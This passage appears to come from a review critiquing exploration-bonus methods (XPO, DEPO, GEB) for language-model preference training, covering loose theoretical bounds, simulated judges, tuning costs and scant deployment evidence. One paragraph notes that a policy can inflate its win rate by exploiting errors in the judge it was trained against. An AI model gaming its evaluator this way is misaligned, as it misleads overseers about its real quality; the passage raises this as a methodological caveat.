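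The bonus weight usually has to be tuned. XPO's theorem gives a formula for it, but the formula contains an unspecified constant and the coverability of the policy class, which nobody knows for a language model. DEPO sets the weight to √T, as its theorem prescribes, but the practical bonus has a different scale from the one in the proof. For GEB, Li and colleagues argue that restricting the bonus to losing responses preserves its effect, because those are the responses the reference model rarely produces. I don't find this convincing, since both responses in each pair come from the same policy.

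Even a faithful implementation of XPO would have no useful guarantee at this scale. The bound on its shortfall in reward grows with the square root of log|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For a network with eight billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 90 billion, so with 60,000 comparisons the bound is more than 1,000 times the range of rewards. The experiments therefore test whether the idea behind each algorithm is useful, and a good result does not confirm the theorem.

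### Simulated judges and missing comparisons

None of the language model experiments collected new human judgments. The judge used by Asghari and colleagues follows the Bradley–Terry model by construction. The judge in the GEB study always picks the response with the higher score, and the programming test works similarly. None of these judges can produce cyclic preferences. XPO's judge scores pairs of responses, so its preferences could be cyclic, but Xie and colleagues did not check whether they were. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well exploration works with the misspecified preferences discussed in the previous section.

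When experiments use the same judge for training and evaluation, a policy can also raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's errors, and better exploration may find more of these errors. This problem affects the main results of Asghari and colleagues and the held-out win rates of DEPO. AlpacaEval 2 is a partial check because its judge, GPT-4, did not supply the training labels. DEPO's lead over DPO was larger there, which suggests that its gains did not come only from exploiting its training judge. The evidence for GEB is weaker because, under the KL penalty, its three versions scored from 0.8 points below DPO to 2.6 points above it.

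Simulated judges also obscure the cost of tuning. Each bonus weight leads to different policies and therefore different comparisons, so a developer with human annotators would have to pay for new labels at every setting. Trying five weights in full runs would take about five times as many comparisons as a single run, far more than the 10% to 20% that a good bonus appears to save. A tenfold reduction in comparisons could offset some tuning, but Asghari and colleagues also developed their methods by trial and error with a simulated judge.

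Most of the bonus studies also do not separate the effect of better data from that of a better loss. A bonus changes both which responses the next policy produces and how the current policy learns from existing data. Researchers could measure the effect of the data alone by training an ordinary DPO model on the comparisons collected in a bonus run. XPO's third round comes closest to this test, but its lead is within the variation between runs.

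In ordinary chat training, most of the exploration bonuses changed win rates by less than 3 points, and some lowered them. The largest gain was DEPO's lead of more than 5 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The typical gain is too small to justify much extra tuning, but a bonus may help more on problems that the starting model rarely solves. Query selection looks more promising for reducing the number of human labels needed, although it is unclear how much of the tenfold reduction came from query selection itself.

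None of the language model studies describes a deployed model trained with added exploration. Li and colleagues cite Claude and the Llama models as real systems in which iterative online training has worked, but they present this as the standard approach, without an exploration bonus. Asghari and colleagues come closest to production conditions, since their prompts came from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for post-training. However, they present their work as an experiment and do not report that Google has used the method in a product.
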